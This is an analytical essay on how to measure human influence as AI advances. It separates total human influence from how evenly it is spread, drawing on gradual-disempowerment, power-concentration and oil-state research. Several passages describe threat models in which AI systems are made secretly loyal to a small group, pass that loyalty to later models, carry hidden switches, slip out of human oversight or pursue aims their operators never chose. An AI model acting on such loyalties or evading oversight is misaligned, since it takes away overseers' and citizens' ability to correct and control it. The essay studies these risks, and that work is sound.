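# Measuring human influence under advanced AI: how much people hold in total and how widely it is spread

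## Total human influence and how widely it is spread

People influence the economy, culture and government by working, buying, voting, arguing and sometimes refusing to cooperate. Some researchers fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will erode this influence as it is adopted in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. They call this gradual disempowerment and want indicators that would detect it. Such indicators can track two things, which may move in opposite directions: total human influence, meaning the share of control over outcomes that all humans together hold, as opposed to AI systems, and the spread of influence, meaning how evenly humans share the influence they have.

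Suppose a country lets AI systems run much of its tax office, its police and its largest firms. At first the systems misread instructions and pursue side goals that nobody chose, so a good part of what happens in the country follows no human's wishes. Because of these faults, officials keep human clerks and police officers, who can stall or refuse an order. Then engineers fix the systems, which now do exactly what a few dozen officials and company owners want. Humans taken together control more than they did a year earlier, because decisions that nobody controlled now follow somebody's instructions. But the clerks and police officers lose their jobs, and with them the power to refuse, so most citizens control less.

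*Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from much the same supposition: AI that reliably obeys its operators makes them very powerful, because they no longer need other people. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that whoever sets the goals of such systems could end up making all the important decisions about the future. A fall in the spread of this kind is power concentration. A fall in the total is a handover to AI, in which influence passes to systems that no human effectively directs. (The example takes for granted that what an obedient machine does counts as its operator's influence. That is a rule of attribution, and somebody has to choose it.)

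### The gradual disempowerment thesis

The thesis in its current form comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025). The paper gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people, which keeps them roughly in line with human interests even when nobody is steering.

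A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas all do their part, mostly out of self-interest, and because she earns money by doing useful work herself. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. States also depend on people to serve as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security services, and any of them may refuse an order. Culture has had a crude safeguard too, because an ideology that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them.

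Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on people is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. It is also what AI threatens most directly. Once machines do a job better or more cheaply, a firm or ministry that insists on using people falls behind its rivals, so competition creates pressure to replace them even if no person or AI plans it. People's deliberate influence then weakens too. A striker has little leverage over an employer who can run the plant without her, and a consumer without wages has less to spend. Voters face a government that lives off taxes on AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, whose rulers live largely off oil or similar revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens.

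We also cannot rely on one part of society to rescue another. Suppose a government taxes AI firms and pays the proceeds to people who have lost their wages. The payments replace the lost income, but the recipients now depend on the state, which depends less on them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this gives the state economic leverage over its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. Under relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth or even grow richer, but their share of influence shrinks. GDP might grow fast and households might live comfortably on dividends or a basic income, while AI systems control a growing share of resources and make a growing share of decisions. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is rich by standard measures, perhaps because AI firms outbid them for land and energy, or because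 markets stop maintaining the supply chains that humans depend on. Their cultural example of relative disempowerment is the Indigenous peoples of North America, many of whose artists produce more elaborate work and reach wider audiences than before, though their cultures are marginal within modern states.

This distinction concerns how much influence people lose but does not specify which people lose it. The comparison also shifts between chapters. In the discussion of the economy, humans lose influence to AI systems. In the discussion of the state, mainly citizens lose influence, to a state that may still have human rulers. In the imagined country, citizens have clearly lost influence to the state, but humans as a whole have lost none to AI.

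Kulveit and colleagues deliberately emphasised humanity as a whole. They remark that the existing debate often centred on the danger that AI would concentrate power among a small group of humans, and they wanted to add the possibility that a great deal of power passes to AI systems at the expense of humans generally. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the most convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment thesis either require misaligned AI (systems whose aims differ from what people want of them) or end in power concentration among humans.

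### What Kulveit and colleagues propose to measure

*Gradual Disempowerment* lists candidate indicators for the economy, culture and states in Section 6.2. It concedes that the task is hard, partly because many of these systems have no outside reference point for judging how well they serve people. The table lists the main proposals, with a guess at how each would behave in the imagined country after the engineers' repair.

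| Indicator | What it compares | Likely reading in the imagined country |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share of GDP | Pay for work with other income | Falls, as income moves from workers to owners |
| AI share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | AI's contribution with that of workers and ordinary capital | Rises, though humans direct the AI |
| Share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes | AI with human managers | Rises if owners delegate the details |
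| Scale of unsupervised AI spending | Spending with and without human checks | May rise, since owners trust systems that obey |
| Wealth in AI-heavy and human-centred industries | One set of industries with another | Moves to AI-heavy industries, whoever owns them |
| Share of widely consumed content that people make | Human with AI authors | Falls, whoever chose the message |
| Prevalence and depth of relationships with AI | AI with human company | Unclear |
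| Complexity of legislation | The law with what people can follow | Unclear |
| AI's role in courts, policy and security forces | AI with human staff | Rises steeply |
| Effectiveness of democratic mechanisms | What citizens ask for with what happens | Falls |

Most of these rows contrast humans with AI. That suits a thesis about handover, but it describes the imagined country poorly. AI's role in the security forces rises towards its maximum there, and an analyst who read that rise as a human loss would conclude that total human influence was collapsing in the same year that the officials gained more control. The last row is the clearest exception, because it measures whether ordinary citizens still get results.

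The labour share is harder to interpret. It reflects differences among humans, since many people live from wages and far fewer live from what they own. But it falls by the same amount whether the lost wages go to human shareholders or to AI systems that keep the money and spend it as they see fit. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes the first possibility, in which AI systems earn no wages, so all income becomes capital income and goes to humans, though to a small fraction of them. A falling labour share is therefore compatible with power concentration, handover to AI, or a mixture of the two. Counting AI's share of GDP separately helps only if the statistician also records who directs the AI and who receives the proceeds.

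Kulveit and colleagues propose more measures than the table shows. For culture, they also want tests of how well AI models can sway people's emotions, write persuasive prose or invent new ideologies. They would watch for feedback between domains, for instance by tracking AI's part in lobbying and financial regulation, through which economic power becomes political power. They leave open how to distinguish AI that augments human capabilities from AI that displaces human influence. In the imagined country, the same system does both, since it augments the minister and displaces the clerk.

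The more recent *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) has the same gap. It describes effective human agency with a single score from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong effective human influence). Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that the score is conceptual shorthand without a calibrated scale, and that it leaves unresolved how influence is distributed among people. A country could score close to 1 whether it is governed by its whole population or by a junta with highly capable machines.

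### An older version of the distinction

The distinction between total human influence and its spread predates the 2025 thesis. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) discussed systems that need less instruction on how to reach a goal, act without a human in between, pursue a measurable objective and plan over long periods. One harm they expected was "collective disempowerment", the weakening of a community's capacity to decide together how to govern itself. They included two possibilities under this term, that power diffuses away from all humans and that it concentrates in the hands of a few.

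Diffusion can happen openly, as when a society decides to let an AI system set tax policy. It can also happen piecemeal, as separate groups each delegate a function because it benefits them, and no single group takes a risk large enough to worry about. Taking the power back may be difficult. Designers struggle to specify the right objective, and a system trained on the right objective may still behave differently in new surroundings. People may also be unable to follow the reasons behind a long series of machine decisions, and Chan and colleagues hold that self-government requires understanding why decisions are made as well as making them. But they insist that ceding power in this way is a human choice and not inevitable.

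In discussing concentration, Chan and colleagues borrow the term "coding elite" from the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade, who use it for the developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors who control the algorithms behind digital life. Chan and colleagues give two reasons to expect this group to gain influence. First, industry already dominates large-scale machine learning research, so large companies will probably deploy the new systems and take most of the profit. Second, more capable systems could do work that software could not do in 2023, such as running a business or deciding national economic policy, which would increase the influence of whoever runs them.

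Putting both outcomes under one heading makes sense because the community loses its say either way, but the shared heading can mislead anyone trying to measure them. A voter who can no longer affect her taxes is in the same position whether the machine that sets them follows a company director's instructions or no one's. A survey of citizens would record the same loss in both cases, so to tell them apart an observer also needs to find out who directs the machine, if anyone does.

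### Four combinations

The total control that humans hold is not fixed, and it can rise or fall whether that control becomes more or less widely spread. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that a government can gain control at the people's expense, but also that one party's gain need not be another's loss and that several parties can lose control at once. As an example of a shared loss, it describes how three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) accounted for 88% of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces, so a fault in those services could affect many firms at once.

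| | Spread up | Spread down |
|---|---|---|
| **Total up** | Every citizen has a faithful AI delegate | AI obeys a handful of officials and owners |
| **Total down** | Everyone draws an equal income from an economy that AI directs | A shrinking minority keeps some control as AI's share grows |

The imagined country belongs at the top right. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the extreme of this case, in which a single country, company or even person holds almost all global power. Humans could then have almost complete control in total, but nearly everyone would have no share in it.

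The example in the top left comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, along with AI delegates that would argue for people's interests accurately and keep pace with the competition that is pushing humans out. If every citizen had a delegate of equal quality, and these delegates took over decisions that machines had been making without human direction, humans would hold more influence and share it more evenly. But delegates that drift from their owners' wishes lower the total even if everyone has one, and influence becomes less evenly spread if the rich can buy much better delegates, even when all the delegates are loyal.

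In the bottom-left cell, a government taxes AI firms and pays every citizen the same income, so spending power is more equal than it has ever been, but AI systems decide what to build and whom to lend to, and no human effectively directs them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mixture of this kind under relative disempowerment. An index of income inequality would show steady improvement. A country can be in different cells for different domains, and this one is in the bottom left only for its economy. The officials who control the payments may gain power over everyone who receives them, and political influence would then become more concentrated even as purchasing power became more equal.

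The example at the bottom right comes from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which presents it as the strongest case for a thesis the author mostly doubts. In it, around twenty leading AI companies compete across several geopolitical blocs. Firms gain an edge by deploying AI that is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power, and people come to think it acceptable for these systems to sometimes pursue their own aims. Some sensible people invest carefully and keep some control, but they are a shrinking minority, and humanity's share of the economy shrinks with them.

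The scenario arises because a person can increase her own fraction of control by doing something that reduces humanity's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans hold 80 of 100 units of influence and one investor holds 2 of them. She hands her business to an AI that outcompetes her rivals but diverts part of the gains to projects of no value to anybody. Others do the same. Her holding rises by half, to 3 units, while the human total falls by an eighth, to 70. If she looks only at her own position, she has good reason to do it again.

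## How AI could increase human control while most people lose influence

An investor who lets a partly faithful AI run her business can gain influence while humans as a whole lose it. If the AI is wholly faithful, humans as a whole can gain control even as most people lose it. Rulers and owners have needed other people's cooperation, which gave those people influence because they could refuse, but a faithful AI could reduce that need.

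### What a refusal is worth

Suppose a president expects to lose an election and orders the country's ten regional police commands to close the polling stations. Her plan works only if all ten commanders obey, and each independently obeys with probability 0.9. (All the numbers are invented.) Although any one commander will probably obey, the plan has only about a 35% chance of working (0.9^10).

A leader whose plan needs all ten of her commanders to comply could replace them with AI systems. If each system independently misreads or drops its orders one time in five, the chance that all ten comply is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so she keeps the humans. Once engineers improve the systems until each fails only one time in a hundred, her chance of success rises to 0.99^10, or about 90%, and she dismisses the commanders.

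The tax office replaced its clerks with the faulty systems years ago because the systems were cheap. Before the engineers' work, one tax assessment in five had a result that no human had intended, and now one in a hundred does.

| | Before the improvement | After the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Police actions that some human chose | 100% | 99% |
| Tax assessments that some human chose | 80% | 99% |
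| Average of the two | 90% | 99% |
| Commanders who can block the order | 10 | 0 |
| Chance that the order succeeds | 35% | 90% |

The average, a crude measure of total human influence, rises by nine points, while ten people lose their say over whether the country holds an election. As in the imagined country, an obedient machine's actions count as its operator's.

Better technical alignment, meaning better methods for making AI do what its operator intends, raises total human influence in the tax office because people decide outcomes that would otherwise have been accidental. In the police, it makes human officers dispensable, so influence is less widely spread. Better alignment also removes a deterrent, because, as 80,000 Hours notes, people will be less willing to use AI systems to seize power if they fear that those systems might turn on them.

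The example probably overstates how much the commanders limit the president, because it assumes that they decide independently. If all ten follow the first one, the president already succeeds 90% of the time and gains nothing from the machines. Real coups often look more like this. According to figures that 80,000 Hours cites, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. The rest of the army may stand aside because soldiers fear bloodshed, do not know what is happening, or believe that the plotters have support. So even before AI, a small group could sometimes take power if everyone else did nothing, but it still needed many people's daily work to run the country afterwards.

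Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, puts this daily work at the centre of her account. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she describes labour as something valuable that everyone can sell and nobody can confiscate. A government can lock a worker up, but it cannot take the worker's skills and use them on its own. Large projects therefore need many people to agree. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million.

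Hadshar also explains why money has so far bought only limited power. A billionaire who wants more work done must find people who have the right skills and do not object to the task. Organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size, and a society takes decades to raise more workers. With capable AI, the billionaire can pay for computing power to run more copies of the AI. Hadshar grants that a shortage of computing power could slow this, but she still expects wealth to turn into influence, and influence into wealth, much faster than today.

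States' need for people has given people influence over decades as well as in emergencies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments extended political rights and paid for schools partly because they needed educated workers to compete economically and motivated soldiers to fight. They add that investment in education by autocratic governments helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies about two generations later. A government that can buy AI systems to replace its workers and soldiers has less reason to make such investments. It may also find these systems easier to manage than officials, who sometimes build their own power bases or resist orders out of conviction, as a successfully controlled AI system would not.

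### When concentration counts as extreme

Autocracies and monopolies concentrated power before AI existed, so researchers who want to monitor the danger have to define how much concentration is too much. Stead and Hobbs propose a threshold in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Adapting a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, they define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, even against resistance. They call AI-driven power concentration extreme when AI lets one actor or a small group acquire enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and this becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The power may be economic, political, military or ideological.

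The definition has three components, and all of them must be present:

- **Acquisition.** AI must enable an actor to gain power. The actor may have better models than anyone else, through a lead that grows slowly, a sudden burst of progress when AI improves AI, or theft and seizure. It may control the hardware. Or it may simply get more out of AI that everybody has, as when a government combines a common model with its existing police force.
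- **Disempowerment of a majority.** The actor must use that power in a way that disempowers most people, for instance through mass surveillance, control over the services on which an economy depends, or manipulation of what people believe.
- **Entrenchment.** The new order must protect itself against challenge, for instance because rivals can no longer catch up, because AI systems preserve a ruler's values after his death, or because society can no longer function without the systems he controls.

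The president's dismissal of the commanders shows how closely these components can be connected. Stead and Hobbs list two kinds of entrenchment that fit her case. One is "human redundancy", in which ordinary people lose the leverage they had through their work, purchases, military service and cooperation with government. The other is "unitary leadership", in which a ruler no longer needs the generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could once have removed her, and a chief executive no longer needs a board and senior managers. The dismissals that make the president hard to remove also gave her the extra power. An analyst who expects acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment to happen in that order may find that all three happened at once.

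I would also separate losing power from having it used against you. Stead and Hobbs define power as an ability, and the commanders lose that ability on the day they leave, even if the president never closes another polling station. This conflicts with Stead and Hobbs's claim that power must be exercised to disempower people. A measure that counts only abuses would miss the commanders' loss until somebody exploited it.

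Another difficulty is that an "actor" can be a person, a company or a whole country. One of Stead and Hobbs's examples is a country whose economy far outgrows the rest of the world's. If that country is a healthy democracy of 300 million people, influence is very unequal between countries but may be fairly equal within that one. The measured inequality will therefore depend on whether the measure compares countries or people.

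### Routes that need no coup

The president in the example uses AI to keep power. Hadshar takes such power grabs seriously, but thinks economic forces and damage to people's understanding of events could also concentrate power, especially in combination.

AI could let people seize power without persuading soldiers to join them. A state might train military AI to obey the head of government instead of the law. A developer might make its AI systems secretly loyal to a person or group. Those systems would behave as intended until they could serve that person or group, and they might pass the loyalty on to the models they help to build. A group with a large lead in hacking might take over or disable an army's machines.

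AI could concentrate influence through the economy. Employers pay roughly $50 trillion a year for human labour, about half of world GDP. If AI took over most of that work, much of the money could go to whoever supplies the AI. Governments that drew most of their revenue from AI companies would have less reason to please voters and more reason to please the companies. In a more extreme case, a single country or company with a monopoly on advanced AI would grow faster than everyone else until it owned nearly everything. Hadshar treats this case as speculative and says the leader would have to start with more than half of world GDP, give up gains from trade, and stop its technology from spreading.

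People might resist either development if they understood it in time. But companies and governments have reasons to keep their AI work secret, and events may move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. Citizens, journalists and judges may come to rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them, because someone trained them to or because nobody checked for bias. Hadshar calls this the least studied of the three dynamics and doubts that it could produce extreme concentration on its own.

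Her account of how the United States might get there without a coup is more ordinary than any of these. Americans still vote, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates, using AI systems that favour the companies behind them. Hardly anyone has a job, so candidates compete to offer the best government payments, and voters go along because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Officials may never receive an order they would want to refuse.

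The example weakens a common reply, that citizens who fought for generations to win the vote would never surrender it. They could keep the vote and still lose influence if the winners of elections no longer needed their cooperation. Hadshar presents this as a possibility, not a forecast. She also said in the interview that if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time, she would expect concentration of power to stay within the historical range and would not worry much about extreme concentration. She accepts that in many scenarios, power would be held by a mix of a few humans and AI systems.

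### What oil money does to governments

No state yet runs without its people, but rentier states, such as those that live on oil revenue, have long funded themselves without taxing their people much. If rulers listen to citizens partly because they need them, oil-rich countries should be less democratic than other countries with similar incomes.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this with data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and measured oil wealth as fuel exports divided by GDP. He used a statistical model to check whether oil wealth predicted the score five years later, controlling for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), the year, and how democratic the country already was.

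Reliance on oil lowered countries' democracy scores. A state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995, where fuel exports came to about 45% of GDP, would lose about 1.5 points. The effect was larger in poor countries. For example, if a country of 20 million people discovered oil worth $10 billion a year, the discovery would raise incomes, which favours democracy, and oil wealth, which works against it. The model predicts a net loss of 0.93 points after five years if the average income was $800 a year before the discovery, and 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

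Exports of food and other farm products showed no such harm. Producing them employs far more people, and most of the money goes to private sellers, so we should expect this result if rulers become less accountable when they can earn money without relying on their citizens.

Ross's tests suggest that lost tax leverage explains at most a small part of oil's apparent effect on democracy. States that relied more on ordinary taxes were more democratic, but accounting for taxation reduced oil's estimated effect by only 17%. The link between taxation and democracy also no longer held when he measured taxation two or three years earlier instead of one. Higher military spending accounted for another 6% of oil's effect, though the evidence for this was weak.

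The more serious problem is that oil states differ from other states in many ways that a model may not include. Researchers can control for differences that stay constant by comparing each country with itself over time, a method known as fixed effects. Ross reported in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant when he did this.

Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), started from this objection, arguing that lasting, unmeasured differences between countries could be producing the whole pattern. They assembled data going back to 1800 to follow countries over long periods. When they plotted resource wealth against democracy for 53 resource-reliant countries, only eight showed the pattern that the oil theory predicts. In 19, democracy and resource wealth rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. In their main model, which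 used fixed effects and covered 163 countries up to 2006, higher oil income was associated with more democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* by rerunning the analysis on the same data. They pointed out that we can learn little about oil from most of those two centuries. No country produced even $100 worth per person until 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies also kept most of the profits from developing countries' oil. Then governments nationalised their oil industries or forced the companies to accept worse terms. By one estimate they cite, the government share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

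If oil weakens democracy by paying rulers, the harm should appear only after rulers start receiving the money, and this is roughly what Andersen and Ross found. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the others did so at more than twice the rate of countries producing at least $100 of oil per person, and at five times the rate of those producing $500. When Andersen and Ross kept the fixed effects in Haber and Menaldo's model but let the effect of oil change in the early 1980s, the effect became negative.

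They also found a mistake in the reasoning from the 53 graphs. Many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, and Haber and Menaldo took this as evidence that oil had done no harm. But countries without oil became more democratic faster, so oil may still have slowed the change in the states that had it. Detecting such an effect requires comparing oil states with countries that had no oil.

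I find this reply convincing on the main point, though the size of the effect remains uncertain. An increase in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowers democracy over five years by one point on a scale of 0 to 100 if the break is placed in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is placed in 1984. Even at its strongest, oil explains only about 3% of the variation in democracy within the oil-producing countries after 1984. Andersen and Ross also say they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the change.

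The pattern also does not hold everywhere. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by the political scientist Thad Dunning showing that oil-rich countries in Latin America have on average been more democratic than their neighbours. But in a review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) concludes that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

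Oil revenue can replace taxes, but it leaves people most of their other ways to refuse the state, because the state still needs them for work such as policing the streets. Ross found no significant link between oil wealth and the number of soldiers a state employs. AI that could also do the work of soldiers and officials would remove far more of a population's leverage, so on this point the oil evidence may understate the danger.

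The comparison with oil states may overstate the risk to existing democracies. Andersen and Ross note that oil keeps autocracies from becoming democracies, but they cite other studies that found no average effect on countries that were already democratic. Ross also saw no sign that oil had damaged democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. Perhaps established institutions can protect citizens even when the state does not need their money. But even in Norway, the most oil-reliant of the three, fuel exports were only about 13% of GDP in 1995. All three states still depended on their people, so these cases cannot show what would happen in a democracy where the state no longer did.

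Oil had little measurable influence on politics while foreign companies kept the profits, which suggests that the effect of AI may depend on who collects the income from it. If governments tax AI heavily, rulers become more independent of their citizens. Otherwise, AI companies gain that independence, and perhaps some leverage over rulers too.

Finally, the oil studies are relevant to only half of the argument. They measure how democratic a government is, which reflects how widely political influence is spread. They cannot test whether obedient AI would increase the total influence humans hold, because oil makes no decisions and its discovery therefore cannot shift control between humans and machines.

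### What could keep influence widely spread

AI may never become capable enough to replace most workers, or it may become so slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Even if AI does become that capable, several forces work against most people losing influence.

If companies keep competing for customers, ordinary people will get better AI at low prices. 80,000 Hours suggests that this could even out differences in what people can do. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer could still get a contract checked, and a small campaign group could analyse a budget as thoroughly as a ministry. Hadshar points out in the interview that many people each have a little leverage today. AI tools that help them coordinate might make the majority more powerful than it has ever been.

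These benefits mostly help people use leverage they still have. Even with an excellent AI organiser, a trade union cannot use a strike to stop a factory that runs without its members. The same AI may also be worth more to some users than to others, as Stead and Hobbs show with the example of a government that has a police force. They also describe a developer that makes its systems available to everyone and still captures almost all of the economic gains.

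Open-weight models offer a stronger kind of access because their developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the models, and the developer cannot later withdraw them. The protection they give depends on how far they trail the best closed models. Suppose the gap is six months. If AI improves steadily, a government that uses a new model to find weaknesses in its opponents' security has six months before they can run the same search. But if AI begins to automate AI research, six months could bring more progress than the previous five years. The lag in months can therefore stay constant while the difference in ability grows, so anyone who uses the lag as an indicator should track both.

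Running a model at scale also requires hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that three companies control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A citizen who owns a copy of an excellent model may still be unable to run a thousand copies of it, as a ministry or a large firm can.

Rivalry among the powerful could also help, because most people who are powerful today would lose if one group took everything and so have strong reasons to prevent it. Foreign rivals have also limited how long a regime can last. Hadshar observes that other powers conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, and that a single global hegemon would face no such threat. Still, rivalry between ten governments may preserve influence for those ten while their citizens lose theirs. It also pushes each government to automate its army and administration before the others do. Hadshar also raises the possibility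 that AI could enforce agreements permanently, which might lead rivals to divide the world and stop competing.

Redistribution can replace lost wages, but it leaves the recipients dependent on the state, as in Hadshar's American scenario. Scholars describe something similar in oil states, where governments use oil revenue to pay for patronage and face fewer demands for a say in government. 80,000 Hours proposes giving legislatures and auditors access to the best AI systems whenever wider release would be unsafe, and building data centres in more democracies. Unlike a monthly payment, these measures would spread the means of checking those in charge.

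We could also restore some of the refusals by training AI to follow the law. The president's AI police closed the polling stations because engineers had aligned them with the president. Law-following police would have rejected the order, and far more consistently than the ten commanders. 80,000 Hours lists law-following AI among its proposed remedies. Other people's lost leverage therefore becomes a ruler's control through a particular kind of alignment, obedience to whoever gives the orders. However, the protection depends on the law, which a president who controls the legislature can change.

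Someone would also have to verify that the machines obey the law and nobody else, and Hadshar admits that such checks can shift power instead of spreading it. Audits for secret loyalties would make it harder for a company to stage a coup, but they would also remove any hidden switch a well-meaning company had installed to stop a government coup.

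## Deciding whether to track the total, the spread or both

The designer of an indicator can track the total, the spread or both, depending on which danger she is worried about. She has to choose early, because the choice determines what counts as a loss and what data she needs. For example, an auditor who removes a company's hidden switch changes who could seize power but not how much power humans hold in total, so an indicator would register the change only if it tracks the spread.

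### The case for the total

Gradual disempowerment counts as an existential risk because of what it would do to humanity as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues fear a worldwide and permanent loss of human influence. They think it could end in extinction, since people need substantial resources and an economy run by AI might use those resources for other things. Inequality among humans is a much older problem. According to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. An index that fell whenever a government rigged a vote would mix this older problem with the loss of human influence to AI.

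People can also recover power from other people. Matthew Barnett, in a forum comment on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, gives the example of the aristocracy, which lost influence because of the industrial revolution. That influence passed to other humans, who could lose it in turn. As long as humans hold power, everyone else can bargain with them, vote them out, rebel or wait for them to die. Human rulers also need food and breathable air, so they have selfish reasons to keep the planet habitable. An AI system might not have those reasons.

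Barnett himself suggests that a gradual and peaceful decline of humanity relative to AI might not be bad, since few people regret the decline of the aristocrats. Tom Davidson argues more narrowly in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that handing decisions to AI that shares our aims could serve us well, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. So even a designer who tracks only the total has to explain why a fall in it would be bad. She might say that the AI systems gaining influence do not serve people, or that human control is valuable in itself.

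### The case for the spread

If one person ran the world, a human would still control it, but humanity as a whole would not. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes humanity's control as a collective capacity to set, and later reset, the goals that determine its future. People don't have that capacity when one ruler decides their future, however firmly that ruler is in charge.

The hope of recovering power later also assumes that people will still have a way to do so. 80,000 Hours argues that opponents of an AI-powered regime might have less chance of overturning it than disenfranchised groups had in the past, because the regime would not depend on their work. Concentrated power could then be as lasting as a handover to AI.

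80,000 Hours illustrates the danger with a fictional company, Apex AI. In 2029 its AI learns to do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives, and Apex gets three of the nine seats. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. By 2035 the economy has tripled, and executives at Apex and one other company steer the council through AI systems that draft its proposals and evaluate the options. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about this hear nothing alarming, because the advisers are mostly weaker versions of the same companies' models.

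These systems do what the executives want, so a designer who tracked only the total would see no decline at any point in the story.

### What people lose under a kind ruler

Apex's executives might be kind. 80,000 Hours accepts that most people could then live in far better material conditions than the richest people do today. Rulers whose position was completely secure would also have less reason to restrict speech or torture dissidents. If a low spread does no harm in such a world, it matters only as a warning of tyranny, and we could measure tyranny directly instead.

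One reply is that kind rulers make mistakes. A small group would shape the future with a narrow set of values that it may never question. 80,000 Hours asks us to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. Several political philosophers also argue that something would be lost even if the rulers made no mistakes.

Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), considers a slave with a kindly master. The master never interferes with her, but he could at any time, so she has to stay in his favour. Pettit says one person dominates another when he has the power to interfere in her choices at will, whether or not he uses it. By this definition, a benevolent ruler with an AI police force dominates everyone in the country. A designer who accepts Pettit's view should record what the most powerful people could do unopposed, as well as what they have done.

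A voter in a country of 100 million people cannot stop the majority either, and her vote will almost never decide an election. If she cares only about how much influence she has, she loses almost nothing when the ruler abolishes elections. In *Rule Over None* (2014), Niko Kolodny argues that people object to being subordinate to others, and that an equal opportunity to influence decisions protects them from this. On that view, her share of influence is worth defending, however small, because nobody else has a larger one.

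Elizabeth Anderson made a similar argument in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999). She holds that equality is mainly about how people stand in relation to one another, and that theories concerned only with distributing goods miss this. On her view, equal payments from Apex's council would not make citizens the council's equals, because they would still depend on a body that they could not remove and that owed them no explanation.

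Kolodny and Anderson give us a reason to care about the spread for its own sake, but we still need to track the total. If AI systems directed everything and no human had any say, nobody would be subordinate to another person, so that world might get a perfect score on an index of equality among humans. Pettit's argument could still apply, but only if an AI system is the kind of agent that can dominate someone.

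### Would everyone lose influence, or only most people?

The choice also depends on which loss is more likely. Kulveit and colleagues think all humans could lose influence. In a reply on the forum LessWrong that covers the economy, culture and the state, Davidson finds their account much more convincing if most people lose influence while those who own capital and control AI keep theirs.

In the economy, humans still own the capital, and AI can invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, they are easy to copy, so competition among them might push their wages down to subsistence level, and governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. In culture, AI may produce most of what people watch and read, but people with money will still choose what to consume. People whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who are flourishing.

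Davidson's argument about the state is the most important one for designing a measure. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the dominant countries. If engineers have solved alignment, these people can ask honest AI advisers whether they are about to lose control, and only a few of them need to agree on a response. After a couple of days with the paper, Davidson's rough guess is that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

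Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the people at the top are so safe. They warn that close oversight of AI labour may fail because the work will be too fast, too large and too complex for humans to follow. Competition also gives firms a reason to relax that oversight. AI may draft a law and advise a minister to pass it, and a review board may need more AI to understand it. Each system could follow its instructions while the combined result drifted away from what anyone wanted, and a dictator would have as much trouble understanding what was happening as a citizen would.

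In a comment under Davidson's post, Kulveit also argued that the person nominally in charge of a state or large company is often closer to its servant, and that institutions will align their AI with themselves. His example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. When its predecessors began collecting customs around the thirteenth century, the monarch had a lot of say over them and could spend the money. The authority still collects in the monarch's name, but the monarch now has little say over it. Similarly, officials might end up approving whatever the government's AI decides.

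The example shows that a title does not guarantee control. But the monarch lost his revenue to other humans, so the example does not show that humans could lose control altogether. Davidson also asked why officials would not notice what was happening and change the AI's goals.

An owner can stay in control without following every decision, as shareholders do today. But she has to be able to tell when the results are bad, and to replace the AI system if they are. That requires AI that reports honestly on its actions, laws that keep property in human hands, and competition mild enough that she can switch the system off without falling too far behind her rivals. While these conditions hold, Davidson's conclusion seems the more plausible one. If they fail, the people at the top could lose control along with everyone else. A designer who wants early warning of a handover to AI could monitor the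 three conditions directly.

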